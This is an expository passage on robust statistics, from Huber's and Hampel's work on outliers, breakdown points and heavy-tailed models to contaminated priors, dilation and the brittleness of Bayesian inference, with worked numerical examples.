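Huber's radius ε determines how heavily sensitivity is penalized, whereas Hampel sets a limit on it. With ε = 0.05 and k = 1.40, the variance term is 1.10 and the sensitivity penalty is 0.15. Before rounding, they add up to the worst-case variance of 1.26 from Huber's theory. Hampel's formulation requires a choice of K, the limit on sensitivity, instead of ε. K cannot be below √(π/2), or about 1.25, which is the sensitivity of the median.

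The influence function is a derivative, so it describes only very light contamination. If 5% of the observations lie far to one side, it predicts a shift of 0.063 in the median, and the true shift is 0.066. At 25%, the predicted shift is 0.31 and the true shift is 0.43. At 40%, they are 0.50 and 0.97. At 50%, the median can move without limit.

Hampel's second concept, the breakdown point, covers heavy contamination. The textbook chapter *Robust estimators* describes it as the largest fraction of the sample that one can change without being able to make the estimate arbitrarily large. It is 0 for the mean and tends to one half for the median as the sample grows. Two estimators with the same influence function can have very different breakdown points:

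| Estimator | Variance, normal data | Gross-error sensitivity | Breakdown point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | unbounded | 0 |
| Mean after trimming 6% at each end | 1.03 | 1.77 | 6% |
| Huber, k = 1.555 | 1.03 | 1.77 | 50% |
| Median | 1.57 | 1.25 | 50% |

The breakdown point is a crude measure, since an estimate can be useless long before it becomes infinite. But it does show the weakness of the symmetric neighborhood, where the worst-case variance of Huber's estimator stays finite even at ε = 0.9. If the contamination can all lie on one side, the estimator breaks down at ε = 0.5. For tests, Fauß and colleagues compare breakdown to the point at which the neighborhoods of the two hypotheses start to overlap.

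### Rejecting outliers

In 1908, the statistician who wrote as "Student" illustrated his new t-test with data on ten patients who had taken two sleeping drugs. The differences between the drugs, in hours of extra sleep, were 0, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.3, 1.3, 1.4, 1.8, 2.4 and 4.6. Hampel notes that many textbooks copied these data as an example of normally distributed observations, although a simple scatter diagram shows that 4.6 lies far from the rest.

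A common rule is to discard any value more than three standard deviations from the mean. Here the mean is 1.58 and the standard deviation is 1.23, so 4.6 is only 2.5 standard deviations away and is kept. The rule can never reject anything in a sample of ten, because an outlier inflates the standard deviation and no value can be more than 2.85 standard deviations from the mean.

The median absolute deviation from the median doesn't have this problem. It is 0.4 for the sleep data, so the value 4.6 is more than eight such deviations from the median. Rejection therefore works best if one already has robust estimates of the center and the spread. Discarding the 4.6 lowers the mean to 1.24. Huber's estimator with k = 1.4, scaled by the median absolute deviation, gives 1.38 without discarding any values.

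Even with a good measure of spread, the analyst will discard some good observations and keep some bad ones. Loh's lecture notes *Robust Statistics* point out that the cleaned data may therefore not be normal either. Suppose all the data are good, with a known standard deviation of 1, and she rejects everything more than two standard deviations from the mean, recomputing the mean and repeating until nothing more is rejected. She loses about 4.6% of her observations. The usual formula, applied to the rest, gives a variance of 0.81/n for their mean, but the true variance is about 1.35/n, so her confidence interval is much too short. Rejecting at three standard deviations raises the variance to only 1.03/n, but most of Tukey's mild contamination falls within that limit and is kept.

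The sharp cutoff also makes the estimate unstable. An observation has the most influence just inside the cutoff and none just outside it. If a cluster of bad values lies at the cutoff, a tiny shift of the center moves the whole cluster in or out. The variance of such a rule is unbounded over Huber's neighborhood.

Hampel proposed a compromise in which ψ rises in a straight line, stays constant and then declines gradually to zero. In one version, it levels off at 2.5 median deviations from the center, starts to decline at 4.5 and reaches zero at 9.5. For normal data, these points are about 1.7, 3.0 and 6.4 standard deviations from the center. The 4.6 in the sleep data would keep roughly a quarter of the maximum pull. Hampel also wanted the computer program to list outliers separately so that somebody would look at them. He reports that some users of least-squares programs had found a remarkably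 good robust method by trial and error, without help from the statistics they knew.

### Heavy-tailed models

One can also keep the idea of an exact model and choose a more realistic one. The geophysicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys analyzed nine long series of careful measurements and concluded that Student's t distribution, with about 5 to 9 degrees of freedom, described the errors well. The fewer the degrees of freedom, the longer the tails. If the t distribution with ν degrees of freedom is correct, the large-sample efficiency of the mean is

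(ν − 2)(ν + 3)/(ν(ν + 1)),

which is 80% for ν = 5 and 93% for ν = 9. For the standard deviation, Hampel gives 40% and 83%. He remarks that an unsuspecting statistician would believe both to be 100%.

Maximum likelihood for the t distribution uses ψ(x) = (ν + 1)x/(ν + x²), so an observation's pull on the estimate peaks at a distance of √ν and then falls toward zero. For the measurements 9.2, 9.8, 10.1, 10.9 and 30 from the discussion of the 1964 estimator, with ν = 5 and scale 1, the estimate is 10.07. If the 30 were 300, it would be 10.0. Huber's estimate is 10.35 in both cases. But the likelihood for the first sample has a second, much lower peak at about 28.3, and a search that starts near the outlier can stop there. Huber's clipped ψ never decreases, so his equation cannot have two separate solutions.

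For moderately long tails, the choice between the two methods hardly matters. Even if the errors follow the t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom exactly, Huber's estimator, with k set at 1.4 robust standard deviations, has an efficiency of about 99%. The two methods coincide if the enlarged model is Huber's least informative distribution, which has a normal middle and exponential tails.

A t model has the advantage of a full likelihood, which also gives standard errors and predictions and extends to complicated problems. But it is a single symmetric family, and it gives no guarantee against a cluster of bad values on one side. The statistician can never establish that the tails have the assumed shape, and so must still ask what happens if the t model is slightly wrong. Hampel adds that a statistical model has to stay simple, and that it is unclear how to use detailed knowledge of an error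 distribution even when one has it.

### Objections and misunderstandings

Some statisticians defended the mean by citing the Gauss–Markov theorem, under which the mean is the best linear unbiased estimator whether or not the errors are normal. Hampel replies that the theorem is about estimating the expected value of the observations, including the wrong ones, while we usually want a value that describes the bulk of the data. He also considers the restriction to linear estimators far too severe. The median and Huber's estimator are not linear, so the theorem does not show that the mean is better than either of them.

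Another defense was that the t-test is known to be robust. Hampel accepts this only in part. If the tails are not too long, contamination changes the level of the test only moderately, but it can greatly reduce the power and lengthen the confidence intervals. In the sleep data, the outlier of 4.6 favors the better drug but weakens the case for it. Including the outlier lowers the t statistic from 5.7 to 4.1, because it raises the estimated standard deviation more than it raises the mean.

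People also confused robust methods with nonparametric ones, which make no assumption about the shape of the distribution. Hampel says the two have basically nothing to do with each other. Robust statistics keeps a parametric model and allows for small departures from it. Nonparametric methods are often robust in practice, but he did not find them very suitable for complex experimental designs.

Hampel did not claim that robust methods always apply. When estimating a population's average income, the few very large incomes are correct and contribute to the average, so an estimator that limits their influence gives the wrong answer. He saw no remedy in this case except to find a suitable model or to take great care over the tails. Whether a large value counts as contamination depends on what is being estimated, so one cannot decide it from the data alone.

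Hampel also foresaw a misuse of Huber's theory. People who had insisted on "optimal" procedures under exact models might switch to insisting on "optimal robust" ones, although that optimality also depends on assumptions, in this case about the neighborhood.

### Whether minimax is too pessimistic

Huber's estimator with k = 1.40 needs only about 5% more observations on clean data. This is one reply to the objection that preparing for the worst distribution in a neighborhood can seem a waste of data, because real data are not chosen to ruin the estimate.

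For tests, the efficiency lost by using a robust method on clean data varies more. Víšek (1981) studied this loss in *Asymptotic Behaviour of the Robust Test in the Rieders Model of Contamination*. His neighborhoods combine contamination with total variation, and his examples use two normal distributions with standard deviation 1. If their means are 3 apart, each additional observation multiplies the error probability of the ordinary test by about 0.32. For the robust test, he proved that the factor is at most 0.41 when both radii are 0.005 and at most 0.65 when both are 0.05, so the test would need up to 1.3 or 2.6 times as many observations. A direct calculation for the same tests gives factors of about 0.35 and 0.41, or 7% and 25% more observations.

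A second reply is that the least favorable distribution is not absurd. In Huber's estimation problem it resembles real measurement errors more than the normal distribution does. To compare the tails, take as the unit the standard deviation of the normal distribution with the same quartiles:

| Share of observations | Normal | t, 9 degrees of freedom | Huber's worst case, ε = 0.05 | t, 5 degrees of freedom |
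|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beyond 3 units | 0.27% | 1.2% | 1.7% | 2.3% |
| Beyond 4 units | 0.006% | 0.24% | 0.38% | 0.77% |

Huber's worst-case distribution lies between the two t distributions that Jeffreys considered typical of careful work. An estimator optimal for this distribution is therefore close to optimal for ordinary good data.

This reply is much weaker for tests. In a test, the least favorable contaminant lies exactly where it makes one hypothesis look like the other, and it moves when the alternative changes. An opponent trying to deceive the statistician would contaminate the data this way, but there is no reason to expect ordinary blunders to follow the same pattern.

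Fauß and colleagues think the charge that minimax methods are pessimistic is sometimes justified but just as often based on misconceptions. They recommend an adaptive method when the statistician can reliably estimate the unknown features of the distribution, because it will usually do better. They recommend minimax procedures if no efficient estimator exists, if conditions change too quickly for estimation, or if the whole shape of the distribution is uncertain. They say the set of distributions should be large enough to contain most of those of interest and small enough for its worst case to be meaningful. If the set is too large, the procedure performs badly under normal conditions, which they call over-robustification.

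### Simulated samples and historical measurements

Hampel, Huber and Tukey spent the academic year 1970–71 at Princeton with David Andrews, Peter Bickel and William Rogers, comparing estimators by computer. Their study, published in 1972, covered nearly 70 estimators of the center, on simulated samples of 5 to 40 observations from many distributions. Because they generated the data, they knew the true center and could measure each estimator's variance accurately. According to Hampel, they included the mean only as a reference, to show how bad it is. He also cites the study to support his tolerant view of outlier rejection.

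Simulation can show how an estimator behaves under a given distribution, but not how often such distributions occur in practice. Stigler (1977), in *Do Robust Estimators Work with Real Data?*, tried eleven estimators on twenty sets of historical measurements of the parallax of the sun (1761), the density of the earth (1798) and the speed of light (around 1880). Physicists now know these constants very precisely, so Stigler could compare each estimate with the modern value. Light trimming improved somewhat on the mean, but the mean compared favorably with many of the newer estimators.

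Simon Newcomb's 66 timings of light from 1882 suggest one explanation. In Newcomb's coded units, their mean is 26.2, their median is 27, and their mean without the two lowest values, −44 and −2, is 27.8. The modern value is 33.0. The three estimates differ by less than 2 units, but all are at least 5 units too low because some error in the experiment affected all the timings alike. No method of combining the observations can remove such an error. A contamination neighborhood with a small ε does not allow for it either, because in that model most observations come from a distribution with the correct center.

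Stigler's result is a fair warning against expecting too much from a better estimator in careful physical work, but it does not refute the case for robust methods. Trained observers made these measurements, and an estimate's distance from the true value reflects systematic error as well as the variance that robust estimators reduce. The data sets also provide little evidence about routine data that nobody has inspected, which worried Hampel because computers were processing more and more of it.

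### How common gross errors are

Hampel collected several estimates of the share of wrong values:

- Engineering data typically contained about 10% "wild shots", according to Paul Olmstead.
- Cuthbert Daniel considered anything from less than 1% up to 20% usual in industrial data. He mentioned one set of about 3,000 observations in which he could find nothing wrong, and regarded it as exceptional.
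- A spot check of medical data in a clinic found 8–12% gross errors.
- In readings of seismograms by different stations, a study from 1966 found 5% certain and another 2% suspected errors.

He concluded that 5–10% wrong values seemed to be the rule. These figures are more than fifty years old and date from a time of handwritten records. Several are the impressions of experienced people rather than systematic counts. They also do not translate directly into ε, because mistakes that land among the good observations are hard to find, and because ε must also cover the longer-than-normal tails found even in large, high-quality samples in astronomy and geodesy.

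A statistician might hope to estimate ε from her own data, but even unlimited data give only a lower bound. Suppose the nominal model is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for three outcomes and she observes the frequencies (0.54, 0.27, 0.19) in an enormous sample. A contamination of 10%, all on outcome 3, produces these frequencies. So does a contamination of 20% with H = (0.30, 0.15, 0.55). In general, if p and g are the nominal and true densities, the data rule out any ε below

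1 − inf g(x)/p(x)

and are compatible with every larger value, since H may partly imitate the nominal model. If the model has unknown parameters, even the lower bound becomes less informative, because a different center or spread may explain some of the discrepancy. The upper limit has to come from knowledge of how people collected and recorded the data.

### What a wrong ε costs

A wrong guess at ε increases the worst-case variance of Huber's estimator only slightly, but Vallinayagam and colleagues found that tests can be far more sensitive to such an error. Their results make it unlikely that there is a simple formula, as they had hoped, for calculating the number of observations a robust test needs from the two distributions and ε.

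Their example has three outcomes and a small number s:

- P₁ = (½ − 10s, ½ + 8s, 2s)
- P₀ = (½, ½, 0).

Outcome 3 is rare, but it can occur only under P₁, so in clean data a single occurrence settles the matter. Contamination of P₀ can produce it too. When the radius reaches about 2s, outcome 3 can be equally frequent under both hypotheses and stops being evidence. The statistician then has to rely on the slight differences in outcomes 1 and 2. The following numbers of observations, which hold up to a constant factor, come from the squared Hellinger distance between the least favorable distributions:

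| Radius | s = 0.001 | s = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 480 | 500,000 |
| about 1.8s | 14,000 | 190 million |
| about 2s | 16,000 | 16 billion |

With s = 0.000001, raising the radius ε by about a tenth multiplies the required sample by more than 80. Vallinayagam and colleagues prove that as s shrinks, the required sample can grow by a factor that is a power of 1/s, even though the change in ε becomes negligible relative to ε. If a statistician knows only that ε lies in some range, the minimax test is the one for the upper end, so a very slight overestimate of ε may greatly increase the sample she needs.

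Underestimating ε can be worse. Suppose she designs her test for a radius of 1.8s, but the truth is P₀ with contamination of about 2s on outcome 3. Her test still counts each occurrence of outcome 3 as weak evidence for P₁. With s = 0.000001, this evidence slightly outweighs the evidence for P₀ from the other outcomes. On average each observation then favors P₁, so the probability of wrongly rejecting P₀ tends to 1 as the sample grows.

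These failures require extreme conditions. With s = 0.001, the same error in the radius changes the required sample size by only about 10%, and the underestimating test still works. With an error of a tenth, problems start in this example only when outcome 3 has a probability below about 0.00016 under P₁. Vallinayagam and colleagues also show that if ε is at most a quarter of the total variation distance d between P₀ and P₁, the required sample size lies between 1/d and 1/d², up to constants, so no jump can be more than quadratic. A small enough change in ε, of order ε², changes the required size by at most a constant factor.

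The type of contamination matters less than its amount. Up to constant factors, a test against total variation of radius ε needs at least as many observations as a test against contamination of radius ε, and at most as many as a test against contamination of radius 2ε. For P₀ = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and P₁ = (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), 1/h² is 5.6 for contamination of 10%, 7.4 for total variation of 10% and 18.7 for contamination of 20%. Subtractive contamination is nearly equivalent to ordinary contamination in this sense, if one increases its radius by a fixed percentage, however small. The same holds for an opponent who sees the whole sample before deciding which observations to corrupt.

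## From contaminated data to contaminated priors (1973 onward)

A Bayesian statistician describes her uncertainty about an unknown parameter θ with a probability distribution called the prior. The likelihood L(θ) is the probability, or density, of the observed data given θ. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the product to a total of 1 to give the posterior, which describes her uncertainty after seeing the data.

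A prior is usually a rough summary of somebody's judgment, so nobody would expect it to be exactly right. In 1973, the year of his theorem with Strassen, Huber published another paper on the use of Choquet capacities in statistics, in which he put a contamination neighborhood around the prior. Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, studied such sets in detail. Their priors have the form

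(1 − ε)π₀ + εq,

where π₀ is the nominal prior, q is a contaminant, and ε is the amount of error in π₀ that the statistician considers possible.

### The range of posterior probabilities

The statistician updates every prior in the set by Bayes' rule and obtains a set of posteriors, a procedure that *Statistical inference with belief functions* (2026) describes for credal sets in general. She wants the smallest and largest posterior probabilities of an event A. If W is the average of L(θ) under the nominal prior, and W(A) is the part of that average from θ in A, then the nominal posterior probability of A is W(A)/W.

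To make A improbable, nature should put none of the contaminant in A, since that would add the same amount to the numerator and the denominator and raise the ratio. It should put all of it at the point outside A where the likelihood is largest, because this increases the denominator most. The lower posterior probability is therefore

(1 − ε)W(A) / [(1 − ε)W + ε sup L outside A].

The upper posterior probability of A comes from putting all of the contaminant's mass at the point in A with the largest likelihood, which adds ε times that likelihood to both the numerator and the denominator.

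Suppose A has nominal prior probability 0.5, the data have probability 0.8 if A is true and 0.2 if it is false, and ε = 0.1. Then W(A) = 0.40 and W = 0.50. The lower posterior probability is 0.36/(0.45 + 0.02), or 0.77, and the upper one is (0.36 + 0.08)/(0.45 + 0.08), or 0.83, while the nominal one is 0.80. The prior probability ranged from 0.45 to 0.55, so the data have both shifted and narrowed the interval. After five such observations, the interval would run from 0.9988 to 0.9992.

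With more than two values of θ, the interval can be much wider. Let θ have a standard normal prior, and let x be a single observation with center θ and standard deviation 1. For A, take the interval that has posterior probability 0.95 under the nominal prior. With ε = 0.1, its posterior probability can range as follows:

| Allowed contaminants | x = 1 | x = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.95 |
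| Symmetric about 0, with a single peak there | 0.94–0.96 | 0.52–0.97 |
| Any | 0.84–0.96 | 0.10–0.99 |

An observation as large as 4 is very unlikely under the nominal prior. It is far more likely under contamination near 4, so even a small amount of such contamination dominates the posterior. The nominal analysis gives 95% confidence in both cases, but the bounds show that in the second case the answer depends mostly on the prior's tails.

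The table also shows why Berger and Berliner considered smaller classes of contaminants, such as the symmetric ones with one peak. Moreno, Martinez and Cano describe further restrictions for somebody who trusts part of her prior. For example, she can require q to agree with π₀ on the distribution of one parameter or on the probabilities of certain regions.

Berger and Berliner gave more attention to another use of the set, picking a single prior from it after seeing the data. They choose the prior that makes the data most probable, called the Type-II maximum likelihood prior. If q can be any distribution, this prior puts the whole contaminant at the value of θ with the largest likelihood. In the normal example, this raises the posterior mean only from 0.50 to 0.58 for x = 1, but from 2.0 to 3.8 for x = 4. For x = 4, however, the posterior also gives a probability of 0.90 to θ being exactly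 4, which is absurd after one observation with a standard deviation of 1. A single-peaked contaminant can't concentrate on the observed value like this.

### Different errors in the prior and in the data

Contaminating the prior does not protect the posterior mean from an outlier in the data. Suppose the measurements are 9.2, 9.8, 10.1, 10.9 and an outlier of 30. Assume normal errors with standard deviation 1 and a normal prior for the center with mean 10 and standard deviation 1. The nominal posterior mean is 13.3, because the likelihood depends on the sample mean of 14.0. With 10% contamination of the prior, the posterior mean can range from about 12.9 to 14.9, still well above the other four measurements, which lie near 10. Huber's 1964 estimate, which uses no prior, is 10.35. The contaminated prior allows for error in the prior opinion about the center, but the analysis still assumes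 that the measurement errors are exactly normal.

Contaminating the error model protects against trusting a bad observation, while contaminating the prior protects against trusting a bad prior. If an observation lies far from the values that are likely under her prior, a statistician with a contaminated error model can treat it as a blunder and stay close to her prior. With a contaminated prior, she concludes that the prior was wrong and moves toward the observation. She can't determine from the data alone whether the observation or the prior is wrong.

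The bias from contaminated data remains in large samples, whereas the influence of a prior shrinks as data accumulate, because the prior enters the calculation only once. In the two-hypothesis example, that influence almost vanished after five observations. In *An outline of a unifying statistical theory*, Hampel (2001) therefore called Berger's robust Bayesian approach, which does not consider neighborhoods of the parametric model, only "half-robust".

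### Exact bounds and two-alternating priors

For contaminated priors, one can find the worst contaminant directly. Wasserman and Kadane (1990), in *Bayes' Theorem for Choquet Capacities*, gave a bound for general sets of priors. It uses the Choquet integral, which extends the ordinary expectation to capacities. For a function f that is never negative and a capacity v, it is

∫ v(f > t) dt, with t running from 0 to infinity.

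Let U be this integral for the likelihood inside A, computed with the upper prior probabilities, and let V be the integral for the likelihood outside A, computed with the lower ones. The posterior probability of A is then at most

U/(U + V).

In the first example U = 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.44 and V = 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.09, which gives 0.83 again.

Wasserman and Kadane proved that the bound is exact if and only if the upper prior probability is two-alternating, the same condition as in Huber and Strassen's theorem. They assume that the set of priors is compact and contains every prior whose probabilities never exceed the set's upper probabilities. The bound combines the largest possible U with the smallest possible V, and in general no single prior attains both. The events that matter for U lie inside A and shrink as t grows, and the complements of those that matter for V all contain A. These events and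 complements form one nested chain, so under two-alternation a single prior attains both the largest U and the smallest V.

The bound can fail to be exact when the upper probability is not two-alternating, as with the two fair coins whose dependence is unknown. Suppose a witness who is right 80% of the time reports that the coins matched. If λ is the prior probability of a match, the posterior probability of two heads is 0.4λ/(0.2 + 0.6λ), which is at most 0.5. The formula gives U = 0.4, V = 0.1 and a bound of 0.8. This bound is still valid, but it combines a prior under which the coins always match with one under which they never do.

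### Dilation

In the first example, the data narrowed the interval from a width of 0.10 to 0.06. Evidence can also widen an interval, and sometimes every possible result would widen it. Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman studied this effect systematically in 1993 and called it dilation.

The two coins provide an extreme case. Before anything is known about the second coin, the probability that the first landed heads is exactly ½ under every member of the credal set. If the second coin is then reported to have landed heads, this probability becomes λ, and if tails, 1 − λ. Since λ can be anything from 0 to 1, the probability is completely unknown after either report.

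Huber's neighborhoods dilate too. Take two independent fair coins as the nominal model and contaminate their joint distribution with ε = 0.1. The probability that the first coin lands heads then lies between 0.45 and 0.55. After either result for the second coin, it lies between 0.41 and 0.59. In general, if one conditions a contamination neighborhood on an event B, the result is again a contamination neighborhood, with the nominal model conditioned on B and the larger radius

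ε′ = ε / [(1 − ε)P(B) + ε].

The nominal model loses whatever probability it gave to outcomes outside B, but the contaminant may lie entirely inside B and lose nothing. This matters more when B is less probable. With fair tosses that are independent under the nominal model, the radius grows from 0.10 to 0.18 after one toss, 0.78 after five and 0.99 after ten. By then the statistician can say almost nothing about the eleventh toss. This could not happen in the earlier example with likelihoods 0.8 and 0.2, because she contaminated only the prior. Keeping the likelihood fixed is not always enough, though, since *Divisive conditioning* (1997) found that dilation also occurs in the large-sample limit in certain robust Bayesian models.

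Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, point out that dilation conflicts with the familiar Bayesian result that free information is worth having before a final decision. Suppose a ticket costs 0.40 and pays 1 if the first coin lands heads. Its expected gain is 0.10 under every member of the credal set. After seeing the second coin, a buyer who goes by the worst case refuses the ticket because the probability of heads might now be 0, so she would pay up to 0.10 to avoid seeing that coin.

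The wide interval is reasonable in this example, because the second toss is irrelevant to the first only if the coins are independent, and she doesn't know that they are. If she did, the set would contain only λ = ½ and the interval would not dilate. But her refusal to buy the ticket troubles many people. The plan to buy it whatever the second coin shows has an expected gain of 0.10 under every member of the set, so she would approve the plan in advance and then abandon it once she sees the second coin.

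Some other updating rules give narrower intervals. Augustin and Schollmeyer compare the generalized Bayes rule, which updates every member of the set, with Dempster's rule, which updates only the members that gave the observation its highest probability. With likelihoods of 0.8 and 0.2 and a prior probability of A between 0.45 and 0.55, Dempster's rule keeps only the prior 0.55 and gives a single posterior probability of 0.83. Augustin and Schollmeyer consider the rule very optimistic and suspect that it overfits. If the prior probability could be anything from 0 to 1, Dempster's rule would give A a probability of 1 after this one observation. The generalized Bayes rule would still allow any probability from 0 to 1, however many observations followed.

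As a compromise, one can keep every prior that gave the observation at least a chosen fraction of the highest probability any prior gave it. A fraction of one half narrows the interval from [0, 1] to [0.67, 1]. Axioms have not settled the choice of updating rule either, since Chateauneuf, Kast and Lapied (2001) derived both Bayes' rule and Dempster's rule from axioms for pessimistic preferences over time.

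### Brittleness

A natural response to Hampel's complaint is to put a neighborhood around the whole Bayesian model, including the distribution of the data. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, did this with neighborhoods defined by total variation and by a related distance. They proved that for nearly any parametric model and any radius α > 0, the neighborhood contains models that lead to opposite conclusions from the same data, if the data are measured finely enough. The posterior value of the quantity of interest can lie anywhere in the range that the original model allowed before the data were observed. This holds for any number of observations.

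One of their examples shows the mechanism. An unknown distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 has most of its probability near 1 if θ is close to 1 and near 0 if θ is close to 0. A statistician who wants to estimate the mean of the distribution gives θ a uniform prior and makes one observation, at 0.5. By symmetry, her posterior estimate is ½. A second model has a narrow notch in the density around 0.5 for every θ below 0.999. Inside the notch, the density is a billionth of its value in the first model. The narrower the notch, the smaller the total variation distance between the two models. But if the measurement is precise enough to place the observation inside the notch, only values of θ above 0.999 can plausibly explain it. Those values are favored by more than 1,000 to 1, and the estimate of the mean is close to 1. If the density is instead notched for all but the smallest values of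 θ, the estimate is close to 0.

The notch works for the same reason that the radius grew in the coin example. A precise measurement has a very small probability under any smooth model, so even a tiny change in the distribution can be much larger than that probability. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013), in *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World*, therefore describe brittleness as an extreme form of dilation.

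The second paper also drops the requirement that the models be close to a given one. Suppose the statistician specifies a prior for only the first k moments (the averages of X, X², and so on up to Xᵏ) of an unknown distribution on the interval from 0 to 1. For every k, the posterior estimate of the mean can still lie anywhere from 0 to 1 as the measurements become infinitely precise. This is less alarming in practice, where precision is limited. Owhadi and colleagues give an explicit bound for one observation. For k = 1, it guarantees an upper posterior value of at least 0.9 when the measurement error is below about one millionth. For k = 5, the error would have to be below about 10⁻²³, which no instrument can achieve. Brittleness may appear at larger errors than the bound requires, but Owhadi and colleagues acknowledge that at a fixed precision it disappears when k is large enough.

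They also considered the objections that the worst priors depend on the data and look unrealistic. Their answer to the first is that worst priors always depend on the data in a sensitivity analysis, so the objection would rule out robust Bayesian inference altogether. Against the second, they ask what happens if no model may make the data very improbable. Suppose the quantity of interest has an upper prior value of ½, and every model gives the data between 1/α and α times some reference probability. In their example the upper posterior value is then

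α²/(1 + α²).

At α = 1 the data are equally probable under every model, so we learn nothing from them. The upper value is already 0.80 at α = 2, and it is 0.99 at α = 10. If we know the probability of each observation to within a factor of 1.1, the upper value is 0.87 after 10 observations and 0.9999 after 50. Owhadi and colleagues conclude that learning and robustness conflict, because we can learn from data only if their probability differs between models, and errors in those differences can mislead us.

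In *When Bayesian Inference Shatters*, Owhadi and Scovel (2013) conclude that, without a separate check of its performance, Bayesian inference for a complex system has about the same guarantee of accuracy as picking an arbitrary value from the possible range. This conclusion goes further than the theorems, which show that some nearby model gives a bad answer, not that the analyst's own model does. Owhadi and colleagues also caution that such bounds are not the only measure of robustness.

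The main reply is that total variation is the wrong distance for this purpose. *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2019) measures a change in the model by how much it alters the log-likelihood, suitably averaged over the prior. The posterior is then stable: a small change in the model moves it by at most a constant times the size of the change. The notch is very large by this measure, because it lowers the log-likelihood by about 21 for almost every θ. *A global Lipschitz stability perspective for understanding approximate approaches in Bayesian sequential* (2025) proves similar stability when only the prior changes.

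The formulas for contaminated priors agree with this. With a fixed likelihood, contamination can move a posterior probability by at most about ε times sup L/W. In the normal example this factor is 1.8 for x = 1 and 77 for x = 4. The posterior is stable in both cases, but for x = 4 the statistician needs to know her prior very accurately.

Owhadi and colleagues had considered another distance, relative entropy, and rejected it as a remedy. Closeness in relative entropy is impossible to test with discrete data, and relative entropy is infinite for many pairs of models on function spaces. Even when models are close in this sense, the sensitivity of the posterior grows without limit as data accumulate. The logarithm of the likelihood raises the same testing problem, since data that rarely fall in a narrow region provide little information about the density there.

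Another way to avoid brittleness is to use neighborhoods that limit the ratio of two priors at every point. *Robust Bayesian methods using amortized simulation-based inference* (2025) uses such sets, called density ratio classes, in which the prior density, up to rescaling, lies between a lower and an upper curve. Updating multiplies both curves by the likelihood, which gives another density ratio class. Suppose the four outcomes of tossing two fair coins have weights between 1 and 11/9 before rescaling. The first coin then lands heads with probability between 0.45 and 0.55, and this interval stays the same after the second toss. An analyst can find the curves by asking an expert for ranges of plausible probabilities and fitting the smallest class that respects them. However, every prior in the class must have tails similar to those of the curves, which excludes the gross errors that contamination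 was meant to cover.

Another possible remedy is to make the data coarser. With finitely many possible outcomes, brittleness disappears once the neighborhood is small compared with the outcomes' probabilities. *Well-posedness of Bayesian inverse problems in quasi-Banach spaces with stable priors* (2017) notes that brittleness occurs in the limit of infinitely fine data, and describes it as an open question whether coarsening gives robust inferences in general.

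Huber's 1965 test also allows total variation neighborhoods but avoids this problem, because Huber judged a test by its error probabilities before the data arrive. A notch around one value barely changes these probabilities, since an observation will rarely fall there. The robust Bayesian takes the worst case after the data arrive, when the notch can be placed around the observed value.

### Choosing a rule

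A statistician who wants to apply Huber's approach to a contaminated prior can likewise choose her rule before seeing the data. Let R(θ, δ) be the expected loss of rule δ when the parameter is θ. Its average over a contaminated prior is largest when the contaminant lies where R is largest, so the worst case over the set is

(1 − ε) × (average of R under π₀) + ε × (largest value of R).

She minimizes the average expected loss when ε = 0, as an ordinary Bayesian would, and uses Wald's minimax rule when ε = 1. Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann had proposed this compromise in 1952, twelve years before Huber's first paper on robustness. They wanted to use previous experience without relying on it completely, so they looked for the rule with the lowest average expected loss among those whose worst expected loss is within a chosen limit. Minimizing the weighted sum gives the same rules, with a different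 ε for each limit.

In the normal example with squared error, the ordinary Bayes rule estimates θ by x/2, pulling every observation halfway toward the prior's center. A compromise is to pull it halfway but never by more than 0.8:

| Estimate of θ | Average loss | Largest expected loss | Weighted sum, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x/2 | 0.50 | unbounded | unbounded |
| Pull limited to 0.8 | 0.56 | 1.64 | 0.66 |
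| x | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Limiting the prior's influence increases her average loss by 0.06 if the prior is right and protects her if it is badly wrong. This works like the clipping in Huber's estimator of location, which limits the influence of each observation.

Economists arrived at similar rules from axioms about preferences. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler showed in 1989 that a person whose preferences satisfy certain conditions acts as if she had a convex set of priors and judged each option by its lowest expected utility over the set. One condition, uncertainty aversion, is that if she is indifferent between two options, she likes an equal mixture of them at least as much. With the two coins, the lowest winning probability over the set of priors is 0 for a bet that they match and 0 for a bet that they differ, but an equal mixture of the two bets wins with probability exactly ½.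 A person with a single prior who was indifferent between the two bets would see no advantage in the mixture.

These axioms leave the shape of the set open. In 2006 Kiyohiko Nishimura and Hiroyuki Ozaki gave axioms under which the set is a contamination neighborhood. A person whose preferences satisfy them values an option at 1 − ε times its expected utility under one prior plus ε times the utility of its worst outcome, the same weighting as Hodges and Lehmann's. Here ε describes the person's preferences, and the axioms do not determine whether it is a reasonable allowance for errors in her prior.

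The axioms concern a single choice. If data arrive before that choice, the person can either fix a complete rule in advance or wait for the data, update every prior and minimize her worst posterior expected loss. The ticket on the first coin showed that the two methods can lead to different choices. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) argues that she should use the second method, called conditional Γ-minimax, only for uncertainty that data cannot resolve. Its version of contamination keeps a single prior for the features that the data can identify and contaminates only the distribution of the other features.

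### A state of belief or a design device

In his 1991 book on imprecise probabilities, Walley treated lower and upper probabilities as the beliefs themselves. If a person's interval for an event is 0.27 to 0.37, she would pay up to 0.27 for a ticket worth 1 if the event happens, and would sell such a ticket for 0.37 or more. Between these prices she need not trade, because she lacks the information to decide. Walley required her prices to be coherent, which means roughly that they should not commit her to a certain loss and should be consistent with each other. The generalized Bayes rule follows from this requirement. *Robust Predictive Uncertainty and Double Descent in Contaminated Bayesian Random Features* (2026) applies the rule to a regression model in which both the prior and the likelihood are contaminated, and derives bounds on the model's predictions.

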